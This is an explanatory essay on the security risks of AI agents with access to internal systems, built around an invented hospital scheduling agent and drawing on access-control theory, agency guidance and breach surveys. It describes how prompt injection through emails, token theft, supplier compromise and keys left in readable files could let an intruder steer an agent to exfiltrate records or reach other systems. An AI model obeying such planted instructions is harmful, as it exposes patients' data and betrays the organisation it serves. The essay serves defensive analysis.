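# AI agents with access to internal systems: how a compromised agent exposes records and helps an intruder go further

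## What agents can reach, and what it means to compromise one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. While a chatbot only writes replies, an agent can also look up a patient, move an appointment and email a confirmation of the new time. To do this, it needs access to the systems that hold records, appointments and mail, so organisations grant that access in advance and leave it in place.

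Anyone who gains control of an agent also gains its access. An agent is compromised when an outsider controls some or all of its actions or access rights. The most obvious harm that can follow is exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation without permission. A less certain harm is lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first system entered to others in the same organisation. Many of those other systems are non-agentic, meaning they contain no AI agent, such as databases, servers and door-entry equipment. It is much harder to establish whether a compromised agent makes them easier to break into than whether it exposes data.

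### The parts of an agent

Every agent has a goal, a model and a set of tools. The goal comes from a person's instruction and may be as loose as keeping a server running. The model interprets the situation and picks the next action. The tools are ordinary software functions that the model can call, for instance to query a database or run a script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adds memory, outside data sources and planning routines to the list. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

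*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how an agent works. The agent takes in an instruction, gathers further material from other systems, processes the results, may act on them, and returns a response. It may repeat this cycle several times on one task, each time giving the model more information.

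*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, treats software as an agent when a model makes its decisions as it runs. Older automation also acts without supervision, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. Instructions to an agent can also be more ambiguous. A button click is a clear instruction and leaves a clear record, but an agent may receive a long email thread with a request to deal with it. The agent then has to work out from the text what the sender wants and how much authority the sender meant to give it.

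### Where the access comes from

Agents usually log in with an access token, a digital key that lets software act on an account without a password. An agent can hold a token in either of two capacities, and the difference matters a great deal once someone takes over the agent.

Under delegation, the agent acts for a particular person. Microsoft's *Agent identity*, documentation for its agent platform, describes how this works. The user signs in, and the platform exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. The agent can then reach only what that user is entitled to reach and has agreed to share. An agent can also act under its own authority through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and often has wide permissions. No user is present in that case, and only the roles an administrator has assigned limit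 what the agent can reach. Microsoft suggests this arrangement for scheduled and background work, including sending email and creating meetings from the agent's own mailbox.

The tokens may be limited in scope and short-lived. On Microsoft's platform, the hosting service proves its identity to the organisation's directory and obtains a token for the particular agent. It exchanges that for a token that works at a single destination, such as a file store, and attaches the new token to the request. The destination checks the agent's roles before granting access. The token exchange runs automatically when the agent uses a tool, and the roles stay in force until someone removes them. An intruder who can steer the agent therefore does not need to steal a token, because the platform keeps supplying them. Microsoft also gives all the unpublished agents in a project one shared identity, and warns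 customers to expect wider damage if something goes wrong with that identity.

Many of these connections now run through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to data and tools. An MCP server sits between the agent and a file store or records database, and provides material to read and functions to call. South judged MCP the most widely adopted of these protocols in late 2025, and noted that its first design included no authentication.

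The rules have tightened since. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a single request under the revision of 28 July 2026. A desktop assistant requests a document from a company file store, which refuses and directs it to the authorisation server that the store trusts. The user signs in there and consents. The assistant receives a token that works only at that file store and presents it with every later request. If the file store needs another service, it must obtain its own token and may not pass on the user's.

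Dissanayaka describes the token as authority lent by the owner. The owner consents once, but the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the owner didn't foresee. South adds that an agent's actions often look the same as its user's, so an organisation investigating afterwards may be unable to tell which of them did what.

Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. This is hard to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues ask how to set minimal permissions for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and they leave the question open for public comment. Designers who cannot answer it tend to grant too much access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and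 an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### A hospital scheduling agent

An invented example makes these permissions concrete. A hospital runs an agent that books appointments and draws up staff rotas. The work is realistic enough. Healthcare Brew's *Agentic AI may add efficiency to healthcare administration* (2025) reported on agents that talk to patients by telephone about scheduling and billing, and BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks*, from the website of a general-practice journal, describes agents that process clinical letters, analyse test results and conduct medication reviews. The invented agent has four kinds of access:

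| What the agent can do | Whose authority it uses | What the hospital wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Read patient records | A service account that covers every patient | To check which clinic and which preparation a patient needs |
| Read and change calendars | Tokens delegated by forty doctors and managers | To find free slots and move meetings |
| Receive and send email | Its own mailbox at the hospital's address | To take requests and confirm bookings |
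| Run commands on the scheduling server | A service account on that server | To restart the overnight job that rebuilds the rota |

A patient emails a hospital to ask for a later appointment. The hospital's AI agent reads the message, opens her record, sees that she needs a scan first, finds a slot in a radiologist's calendar and writes back. Later it restarts the stalled rota job. Nobody approves any of these steps, and the hospital would see little reason to require approval for most of them.

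### What an intruder would get from it

Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), the European police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, describes the main uses of stolen records. Criminals hold the data hostage or threaten to publish it, use it to create false identities and apply for loans, credit cards and subsidies, or sell it. Other criminals often buy stolen data and exploit it again, according to the agency's 2026 assessment, as quoted in ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*.

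Ransom demands give the clearest measure of what medical records are worth to criminals. In July 2025 intruders got into the files of Cookeville Regional Medical Center, a 309-bed hospital in Tennessee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) reported that the breach affected 337,917 people. A criminal group called Rhysida claimed responsibility, demanded 10 bitcoin, then worth about $1.15 million, and posted sample files online. It is not clear whether anyone paid. No AI agent was involved, but the records were of the same kind that the invented scheduling agent can read.

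Calendars can also help criminals commit fraud. Europol says that details such as a person's location, contacts and working relationships let criminals tell a more credible story, and that some of them impersonate executives or employees to get money transferred. A calendar holds many of those details in one place and keeps them current. It would show, for example, that the hospital's finance director is on a flight on Thursday afternoon and meets the same equipment supplier every month. A fraudster could then send a false invoice in that supplier's name while the director cannot take a call about it. Access to the agent's mailbox would also let the fraudster send the message from a real hospital address.

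Access to a server's operating system, the software that runs the machine, lets an intruder run programs of their choice. This gives them a base for further attacks, rather than just records and calendars to steal. Europol calls access to a victim's account or system the critical part of most cybercrime, because from there criminals can spread malicious software, impersonate the victim or compromise the wider network. Sellers known as initial access brokers specialise in breaking into organisations and selling that access, often to ransomware groups. Some servers are less useful to an intruder than others, though. If the scheduling server connects only to the rota database, and the agent's account on the server can do little besides restart one job, an intruder who can run commands there may get no further.

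### White's claim

In *Healthcare Facilities Face a New Threat* (SecurityInfoWatch, 25 June 2025), James White wrote that attackers who control an agent with access to patient records, physicians' calendars or a hospital's operating systems can obtain highly sensitive data and also "intel that can help them hack non-agentic systems". White argued that an agent differs from the usual targets because it already has access to internal systems and can carry out many operations at once. By the time IT staff realise what has happened, a compromised agent may have gone through every employee's calendar, the patient records and the financial databases.

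White was chief technology officer and president of CalypsoAI, which sold attack testing and protective filters for AI systems, so he had a commercial interest in the article's recommendation of continuous attack testing. F5, a larger technology company, agreed to buy the firm that September for $180 million, according to CalypsoAI (2025). The warning may still be right, but the article names no agent that an intruder had actually taken over, so in June 2025 it was a forecast based on how agents work. Government agencies with nothing to sell have since come to a similar view. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a malicious actor can use a compromised agent as an insider threat that removes data, disables defences or assists other attacks while appearing to function normally. They also base their warning on how agents are designed, and the scenarios they use to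 illustrate it are invented.

Anyone who controls an agent can, almost by definition, access its data. How much data depends on the agent's permissions. The agent in the invented example could read every patient's record, but with tokens from forty people it could not mine every employee's calendar. Speed is less distinctive than White suggests, since a conventional script with the same token could copy a database just as fast. The agent's advantages to an intruder are that it can turn a vague order into a search across several systems at once, and that its actions appear in the logs under a trusted name, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre expects to delay detection.

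White's "operating systems" is also ambiguous. The term usually means software such as Windows or Linux, but the same article discusses future agents that manage building security and energy use or monitor patients on drips, so White may have meant the systems a hospital runs on. The computing sense is the one that fits the scheduling agent.

An agent might supply an intruder with intelligence in two senses, but White's word "intel" most naturally means information. The hospital agent holds the names of the servers it connects to, the messages in its mailbox, notes from earlier tasks, and perhaps keys to other services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre observes that agentic systems are attractive targets because they collect users' requests, internal documents and secrets such as API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to one another. With such a key, an intruder can go after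 a database that has no AI in it, without needing anything more from the agent.

The other sense is the model's skill. Mark Stockley, a cybersecurity expert, told Healthcare Brew in July 2025 that agents are good hackers and can pursue attacks on criminals' behalf. He was speaking of agents that criminals set to work, so his claim doesn't necessarily apply to a scheduling agent that belongs to the victim. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) separate threats to agents from the use of agents in attack and defence. They also argue that each drives the other, since a more capable agent does more damage when an attacker uses it.

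An audit of the hospital agent's files and permissions would show what an intruder could learn from it, but finding out whether it could break into anything would require testing the model with the tools and restrictions it has in that hospital. A skilled model is of little use to an intruder if it refuses the task or has no tool that reaches the target. An intruder who already has a capable model would gain even less from the agent's skill, and would want the agent mainly for its position inside the network.

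### Three routes to control

Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's email as the same kind of language. Xu and colleagues call the failure to separate them "instruction boundary collapse". The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email that leads a mail-reading agent to download malicious software. In the hospital, an attacker would need only the email address patients use to send requests.

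In such a case, the agent uses its own authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks that authority and never holds a token. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker's control is partial and unreliable, because the model may ignore the planted text and the attacker learns nothing unless the agent sends something out. Researchers who test the method therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the test attack's stated goal.

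An intruder who steals an agent's token may not need the model at all. Europol describes how infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords, application tokens and the small files that keep a browser logged in, let criminals enter a service as a user who has already signed in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents' keys are easiest to steal when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. An intruder who presents the hospital agent's token directly to the records system bypasses the model and any caution its developer trained into it. The intruder is then limited only by when the token expires, where it works and which roles it carries.

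Tokens and data can also leak from a supplier. White told Healthcare Brew that healthcare companies are likely to buy agents from outside vendors, often start-ups that build on another firm's model or cloud service, and that this puts patient data in more places where someone can steal it. Supplier breaches already affect hospitals even when no agents are involved. The Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report* (2026) records that a breach at Oracle Health affected 263,000 patients of Union Health System in Terre Haute, although nobody had hacked Union itself.

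The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which an organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly checking the component's permissions. An intruder compromises the component. Because the agent keeps using approvals it obtained at start-up, the intruder can use account functions that should need fresh permission each time. The intruder then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

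An intruder can also get in through an employee's account. At Triad Radiology Associates in North Carolina, an outsider had access to one employee's email account between 11 and 30 July 2025. The breach affected 11,011 patients (AuntMinnie, *Triad Radiology data breach affects more than 11K patients*, 2026). No agent was involved there either, but if the employee had been using one, the intruder could have asked it in plain English to find whatever was worth taking.

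What such a request can reach depends on whose permissions the agent uses. A properly delegated agent is limited to the employee's own permissions, so it mostly saves the intruder time. An agent with a service account may have access to much more. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a user outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The hospital's scheduling agent has the same weakness. A booking clerk who may open only one clinic's files can query an agent that reads every clinic's files, and so can anyone who has the clerk's password.

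## What access-control theory says about an agent that can be misled

Long before language models, computer scientists described the flaw that lets a booking clerk read every clinic's files through the hospital's agent. Their work belongs to access-control theory, the study of who or what may use which parts of a computer system. The theory explains much of what an intruder could do with an AI agent. It applies less well when someone misleads the agent with planted text, because a conventional program never has to infer its instructions from prose.

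### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collects design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in. Another is complete mediation, under which the system checks permissions on every access to every object. The paper also describes two ways to record those permissions. An access control list names everyone who may use an object. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names.

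Least privilege does not fully solve the problem of programs that need wide permissions to do their work but also take requests from people who have very few. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls nearly true, from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, and they could name a file where the compiler should put debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

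The company kept its billing file in a directory where the compiler had permission to write. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

None of the obvious repairs works well. If the compiler blocks writes to the billing file, other sensitive files in the directory are still at risk, and somebody has to update the compiler whenever a new one appears. If it blocks writes to the whole directory, it also stops people who are entitled to write there. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence.

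Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority both from the customer who ran it and from its own licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. In his remedy, the customer would hand the compiler a capability, a ticket that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle, so he had a product to promote, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

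### The formal definition, and a case it leaves out

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put Hardy's problem into notation. They write permissions as a relation R, which is a set of pairs. If the pair (clerk, clinic files) is in R, the clerk may open those files. A confused deputy occurs when an agent, working for a user who has properly signed in, accesses a resource for which

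(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The problem arises when a user asks for a resource they have no permission to use, and an agent that does have permission carries out the request. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. The hospital's booking clerk is in the same position.

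In principle, the solution is to check the user's permissions instead of the agent's, as a properly delegated token allows, but common software for building agents does not do this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three such toolkits and found that all three controlled which tools a model could call, but none checked by default whether a particular call was authorised for the account or amount involved.

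Planted text creates a different problem because the instruction comes from someone other than the user. Suppose a physician asks the agent to summarise her morning email, and one message contains an instruction to collect her patients' records and send them to an outside address. The physician and the agent are both allowed to read those records, so both pairs are in R, and a check of her permissions would let the agent open the files.

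*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the traditional case, where it is unclear which person the program is serving, from planted text, where it is unclear what that person meant. Many writers still call the second case a confused deputy, because the sender of the email lacks the authority that the agent uses. The formal definition is narrower because it compares the agent with its signed-in user, and the sender of the email isn't a user.

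Siu and colleagues therefore define planted-text attacks separately, by two conditions: the instruction that caused the action came from a source that had not signed in, and the action does not serve the user's task. Both conditions are necessary because outside text often contains instructions that an agent should follow. Their example is a cooking assistant that reads "bake at 350°F" on a recipe website. Most of the hospital agent's job is following instructions from outsiders, such as a patient's written request for a later appointment.

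Protection therefore depends mostly on the second condition, that an action serves the task. No table of permissions contains this information, so someone or something must judge it. Siu and colleagues represent this judgement with an idealised function that always returns the right answer, and they acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it.

One of their examples shows how hard the judgement is. A recipe page includes an instruction to charge a particular one of the user's payment cards, and the assistant follows it when buying the ingredients. They class this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though they accept that the purchase serves the task. Yet their combined formula for a secure action allows any outside instruction whose action serves the task, so it would allow this purchase. A hospital would face the same difficulty with a referral letter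 that asks for a patient's results to be sent to a new address. Sending results to a referring clinic is ordinary work, but the address may not belong to the clinic.

The permission relation R is more useful when data leaves. Siu and colleagues add a rule that information may flow to a destination only if R permits it. R would not connect the physician's patients to a stranger's address, so the outgoing message would fail the check. But to apply the rule, a system has to know which records the message draws on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other companies, treats this as an open research problem because a language model mixes all its inputs together.

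### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never run the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models offer no equivalent. A model receives commands and other text together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one.

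Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, makes the same point in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He adds that these models are useful because they follow instructions in text, so a developer cannot simply remove that ability.

Developers add labels to the text to show the model which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to give each a different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels govern how a model represents text internally. The researchers put different labels around copies of the same passages, then trained a simple classifier to identify each copy's label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only from their effect on that activity.

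They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the passages of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every label and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the passages outweighed the label. In tests with planted commands, attacks succeeded more often the more strongly the model's internal activity misidentified the commands' source. The labels reach the model, but an attacker who imitates the right style can override them, which explains the failure better than the fact that models read one stream of text.

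Better training might narrow the gap. Whether it could close it is a mathematical question, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit. They consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If the two kinds of source are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

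error = ½ × (1 − TV).

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If a model kept them almost entirely apart, with a TV of 0.98, the observer would still be wrong 1% of the time.

Models first convert each word into a list of numbers, and a word such as "send" becomes the same list whoever wrote it. The lists for trusted and untrusted text therefore overlap, so the error in telling them apart cannot be zero. Later layers determine what the model does, and for those layers Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. They then show that untrusted text contributes to the calculations that determine the model's actions, and that finite training cannot guarantee the right behaviour for the unlimited number of ways to encode the same message.

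The result is narrower than its title suggests. Pant and colleagues prove that no one can guarantee consistency, which means that a model's decisions about tools depend on what outside text means and not on how its author disguised it. Consistency doesn't make a model safe. A model that sent out patient records whenever an email contained a request for them, in any wording, would be perfectly consistent. The theorem also does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether an action may go ahead. It rules out a complete fix inside the usual kind of model, but not safeguards that a hospital builds around the model.

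Even a perfect separation of instructions from data might not stop an agent from being misled. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. They argue that an attacker can always invent a setting in which a forbidden flow looks proper, and that a defender who tightens the norms in response will block some proper flows. For example, an email could claim to come from an emergency department and give a plausible reason for needing a patient's history, without containing anything that looks like a command. An agent that sent the history would be mistaken about the facts, and a human receptionist could make the same mistake.

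### How many records one agent exposes

If nobody can guarantee that the agent will ignore planted text, we need to know how much it could disclose. Suppose the invented hospital has 40 physicians with 1,500 patients each, and no two physicians share a patient. The number of records the agent can reach depends on whose permissions it uses.

| Permissions the agent uses (invented example) | Records within reach | Share of all records |
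|---|---:|---:|
| A service account that covers every patient | 40 × 1,500 = 60,000 | 100% |
| One physician's own rights | 1,500 | 2.5% |
| One physician's list for one day | 20 | 0.03% |

Every row has the same language model, equally vulnerable to planted text, but the worst case is smaller by a factor of 3,000 in the last row than in the first.

The agent books for all 40 physicians, so if it holds all of their daily lists at once, it can reach 800 records. To keep to the smallest figure, 20, the hospital would have to run each physician's requests separately, with separate permissions. Even then, the lists change every day, so an intruder who controlled one physician's agent undetected for 20 working days could collect up to 400 records.

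Tight limits on an agent's access can also block legitimate work. A patient who calls on Monday to move Friday's appointment isn't on Monday's list, so an agent restricted to that list cannot help. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why choosing the right permissions is harder for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent's task isn't known until a user types it. A person or program must then work out the right permissions from a request in ordinary language, and must do so again when the user adds another request. By then, the agent may already have read an attacker's text.

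David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the hospital agent could open only a patient's own record and appointments while handling that patient's email, so text planted in the email could expose at most one patient's record. The hospital would still have to verify who sent the email, since the address alone does not prove it. The rule is also little help to a physician who wants a summary of an inbox with messages from 30 people.

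### Theft also needs a way out

An attacker who makes the agent open 60,000 records still needs a way to receive them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the set of three features that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information outside. The hospital agent has all three, because it reads records, accepts email from anyone and replies.

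Theft by planted text fails if any one of these three conditions is missing. If the agent had no access to records, it would have nothing worth stealing. If it took requests only from hospital staff, strangers would have no way to give it their text. If it could not send anything out, the records would stay in the hospital. Each of these changes would take away some of what the hospital bought the agent to do. In the cases Willison has collected, vendors usually chose to block the agent from sending data out.

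An agent can send data out through channels that are easy to overlook. Willison lists web requests, images that load from an outside address and links that a user might click, as well as email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks on real agents and finds that information flowed somewhere it should not have in all eleven, while the agent had more permissions than it needed in at least six. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so the proportions don't show how common these failures are in attacks generally. Still, the cases suggest that limiting what an agent can read leaves much of the problem unsolved.

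The missing safeguard is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent that a hospital buys from a vendor is a borrowed program in this sense.

The trifecta covers only one kind of attack. An intruder who has stolen a clerk's password can ask the agent a question and read the answer on the screen, with no need for planted text or an outgoing email. An agent that cannot send data out could still cancel a clinic's appointments or stop the overnight rota job if planted text led it to.

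### When reach includes keys

The figures in the table assume that the agent reads only records. Its reach grows if something it can read contains a key to another system. Suppose the hospital has restricted the agent to one physician's daily list of 20 patients, but the agent can also read a file on the scheduling server that holds a key to the main records database. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, R contains (agent, file) and (key, database) but not (agent, database). Anyone who controls the agent can still take the key from the file and use it to open the database, so the worst case goes back to 60,000.

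A reviewer who goes through the agent's permissions one at a time would miss this, since each looks harmless. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes this criticism of least privilege in general and identifies two other ways an agent's reach can grow. An agent may be able to approve other people's access to data it cannot open itself. It may also influence other agents that have their own permissions. If the hospital let its agent approve temporary access for visiting doctors, the agent could expose records without opening them.

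Complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, fails for the same reason. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a layer of software between agents and their tools, requires that an agent have no second path to the same data, such as a credential that bypasses the checks. A key in a file the agent can read violates that requirement.

On this point, theory partly supports James White's warning about non-agentic systems, since the records database contains no AI. But this support holds only if the key is still valid, the database accepts a connection from wherever the intruder is, and the account behind the key has useful permissions. A hospital that keeps no keys where the agent can read them has closed this route, though the agent may still hold information that helps an intruder in other ways.

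### Whether any of this is new

Some designers of agent security systems see their work as applying existing principles to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces its rules to Saltzer and Schroeder and says that the principles "are not new; their application to agentic systems is". *AgentKernel* makes the same distinction.

Much of the argument rests on old premises. Programs have long had more authority than the people who send them requests, and outsiders have long controlled part of a program's input. Permissions limited the damage in 1975 as they do now, and attackers have always needed a way to get stolen data out. Computers have also long confused data with instructions. Pant and colleagues compare planted text with the buffer overflow, in which an attacker writes data into a computer's memory so that the machine runs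 it as code. Engineers knew of that weakness in the 1970s, and it took about three decades of overlapping defences to contain it.

Databases and processors treat commands and data differently by design, so engineers could enforce the distinction there. David C argues that a language model has no place to enforce it, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk an organisation can reduce but not remove. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on the security of healthcare agents, likewise describes prompt injection as a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

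A conventional access check gives the same answer to the same request every time, but a model's answer may vary. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that controls access and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and note that attackers can exploit the other 1%. If an attacker sent 100 such requests, and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near copy. The calculation also leaves out an attacker's ability to learn from failures and change the wording.

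Secure systems also rarely need instructions from strangers. The nearest precedent, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, is software that loads new code while it runs, as a web browser does on almost every page. A browser can identify the address each script came from and runs the script inside strict limits. An agent usually has poor information about where an instruction came from and no dependable way to limit what it can affect. Lan and colleagues add that attackers need less technical knowledge than before, because the model translates ordinary language into whatever form the tools require.

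The old remedies still help, and Hardy's helps more than the phrase "inherently confusable" suggests. If the agent held a ticket for only one patient's record while it read that patient's email, planted text could still mislead it completely, but the agent would lack the authority to open a second record. The remedy is not enough when a single task properly needs private data, a stranger's text and an outgoing message, as handling the physician's inbox may.

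An agent is in some ways more like a receptionist than a compiler. Callers can mislead receptionists, and hospitals don't expect training to prevent this entirely, so they limit what one receptionist can release and require a second check for unusual requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a similar approach to agents, treating the model as an untrusted component and using software outside it to enforce the rules. David C, who stresses how much is new, also recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model. The two sides disagree more about what to call the problem than about what to do. The objection is right about the principles and the damage, but wrong if it implies that developers could already adopt a fix like the one for SQL injection.

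Theory cannot show how often any of this happens. The figure of 60,000 counts permissions, and it would be the same if nobody ever attacked the hospital. Pant and colleagues prove only that an error rate is above zero, so it could be one in ten or one in ten billion. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks described in 87 papers all fit their definitions, but researchers seldom write papers about attacks that fail. David C draws an analogy to the wave of breaches that followed the spread of SQL databases across the web, and fears another like it. Whether it comes depends on how many agents have this much access, how many criminals try to exploit them and how often the attempts succeed.

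## How much access agents hold: surveys, audits and breach registers

Most figures on how many organisations run agents and what those agents are allowed to access come from surveys by companies that sell security products. Researchers have also scanned the internet for agents and MCP servers that outsiders can reach. These counts don't depend on what companies are willing to disclose, but the scans miss agents behind a firewall, where a hospital would normally keep its scheduling agent.

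### What organisations report

White wrote in SecurityInfoWatch that 93% of IT leaders across all industries planned to adopt AI agents within two years. The article gives no source for the number, and plans to adopt agents don't show how much access the agents will get.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises its latest annual study of data breaches, produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The study draws on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's alert *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*.

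Half of these organisations had deployed AI agents to hunt for intruders or respond to them. That figure excludes agents for scheduling, billing or customer service. It also cannot represent organisations in general, because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach.

Only 40% of the surveyed organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. Fewer than half were securing "non-human identities", the industry's term for the accounts and keys that belong to programs, including agents. IBM says these identities are hard to inventory. The survey figure doesn't measure how many organisations could list them all, since a company may secure the accounts it knows about and miss the rest.

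About one in five of the 602 organisations reported an AI-related breach, which IBM defines as an attack on AI models or applications. Of these roughly 120 organisations, 92% lacked proper AI access controls and about 10 had them. A rough calculation makes the controls look very effective. If 40% of all 602 organisations (about 240) had the same controls, then 4% of those with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 31% of those without.

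That comparison is weaker than it looks. The term "access controls" may have had different meanings in the two questions, and a manager who has just dealt with an AI breach is likely to conclude that the controls were not proper. An "AI application" may also be a chatbot with no tools. The share without proper controls was 97% in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), but the five-point drop from that figure amounts to only about six organisations in the 2026 group.

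IBM has a commercial interest in these results. It advertises its data-security products on the page that reports them, and its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) urges readers to "secure agentic identities". Its account of the causes is less self-serving, because it says many of the AI-related breaches began with familiar faults, such as compromised software interfaces, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services.

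Sophos, another security vendor, surveyed 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders and found that 71% of their organisations had suffered at least one identity-related breach in the previous 12 months (Security Management, 2026). The magazine blames lax management of AI agents and other non-human identities in its headline, but an identity-related breach can also start with an employee's stolen password, so the figure doesn't measure how many breaches involved agents.

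Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, draws on monitoring data as well as breach cases in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Among users of AI services, 67% signed in through accounts that did not belong to the company. These figures cover chatbots as well as agents. Private accounts make it harder for an organisation to list what its AI tools can access, because its IT department has little chance of reviewing permissions that employees grant from them.

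### What scans find

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 possible MCP servers using two search engines for internet-connected machines. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. A manual check of 100 found one false match.

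Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login. An outsider can send requests to these servers directly, without compromising an agent. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

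Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard by which a user lends a program access without handing over a password, and found at least one flaw in every server. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. However, the researchers could not test 316 other servers because of strict company access controls. Their sample therefore leans towards servers that are open to outsiders, and might well have left out a hospital with good controls.

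*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), by an independent security researcher, reports on scans in July 2026 that confirmed 640 MCP servers. Of the 414 tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the Fudan scan, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and 29% of all servers in that scan used a fixed token or key instead. The 40.55% figure is therefore the better estimate of the share of servers on the public internet that are open to anyone.

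Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server's own machine. The invented hospital agent has the same kind of power over its rota server. The number of exposed machines is probably below 687, because one server can offer many such tools. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had gone three days later. Padilla takes this as evidence that developers put servers online without a security review. It would also fit the Fudan team's finding that most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations.

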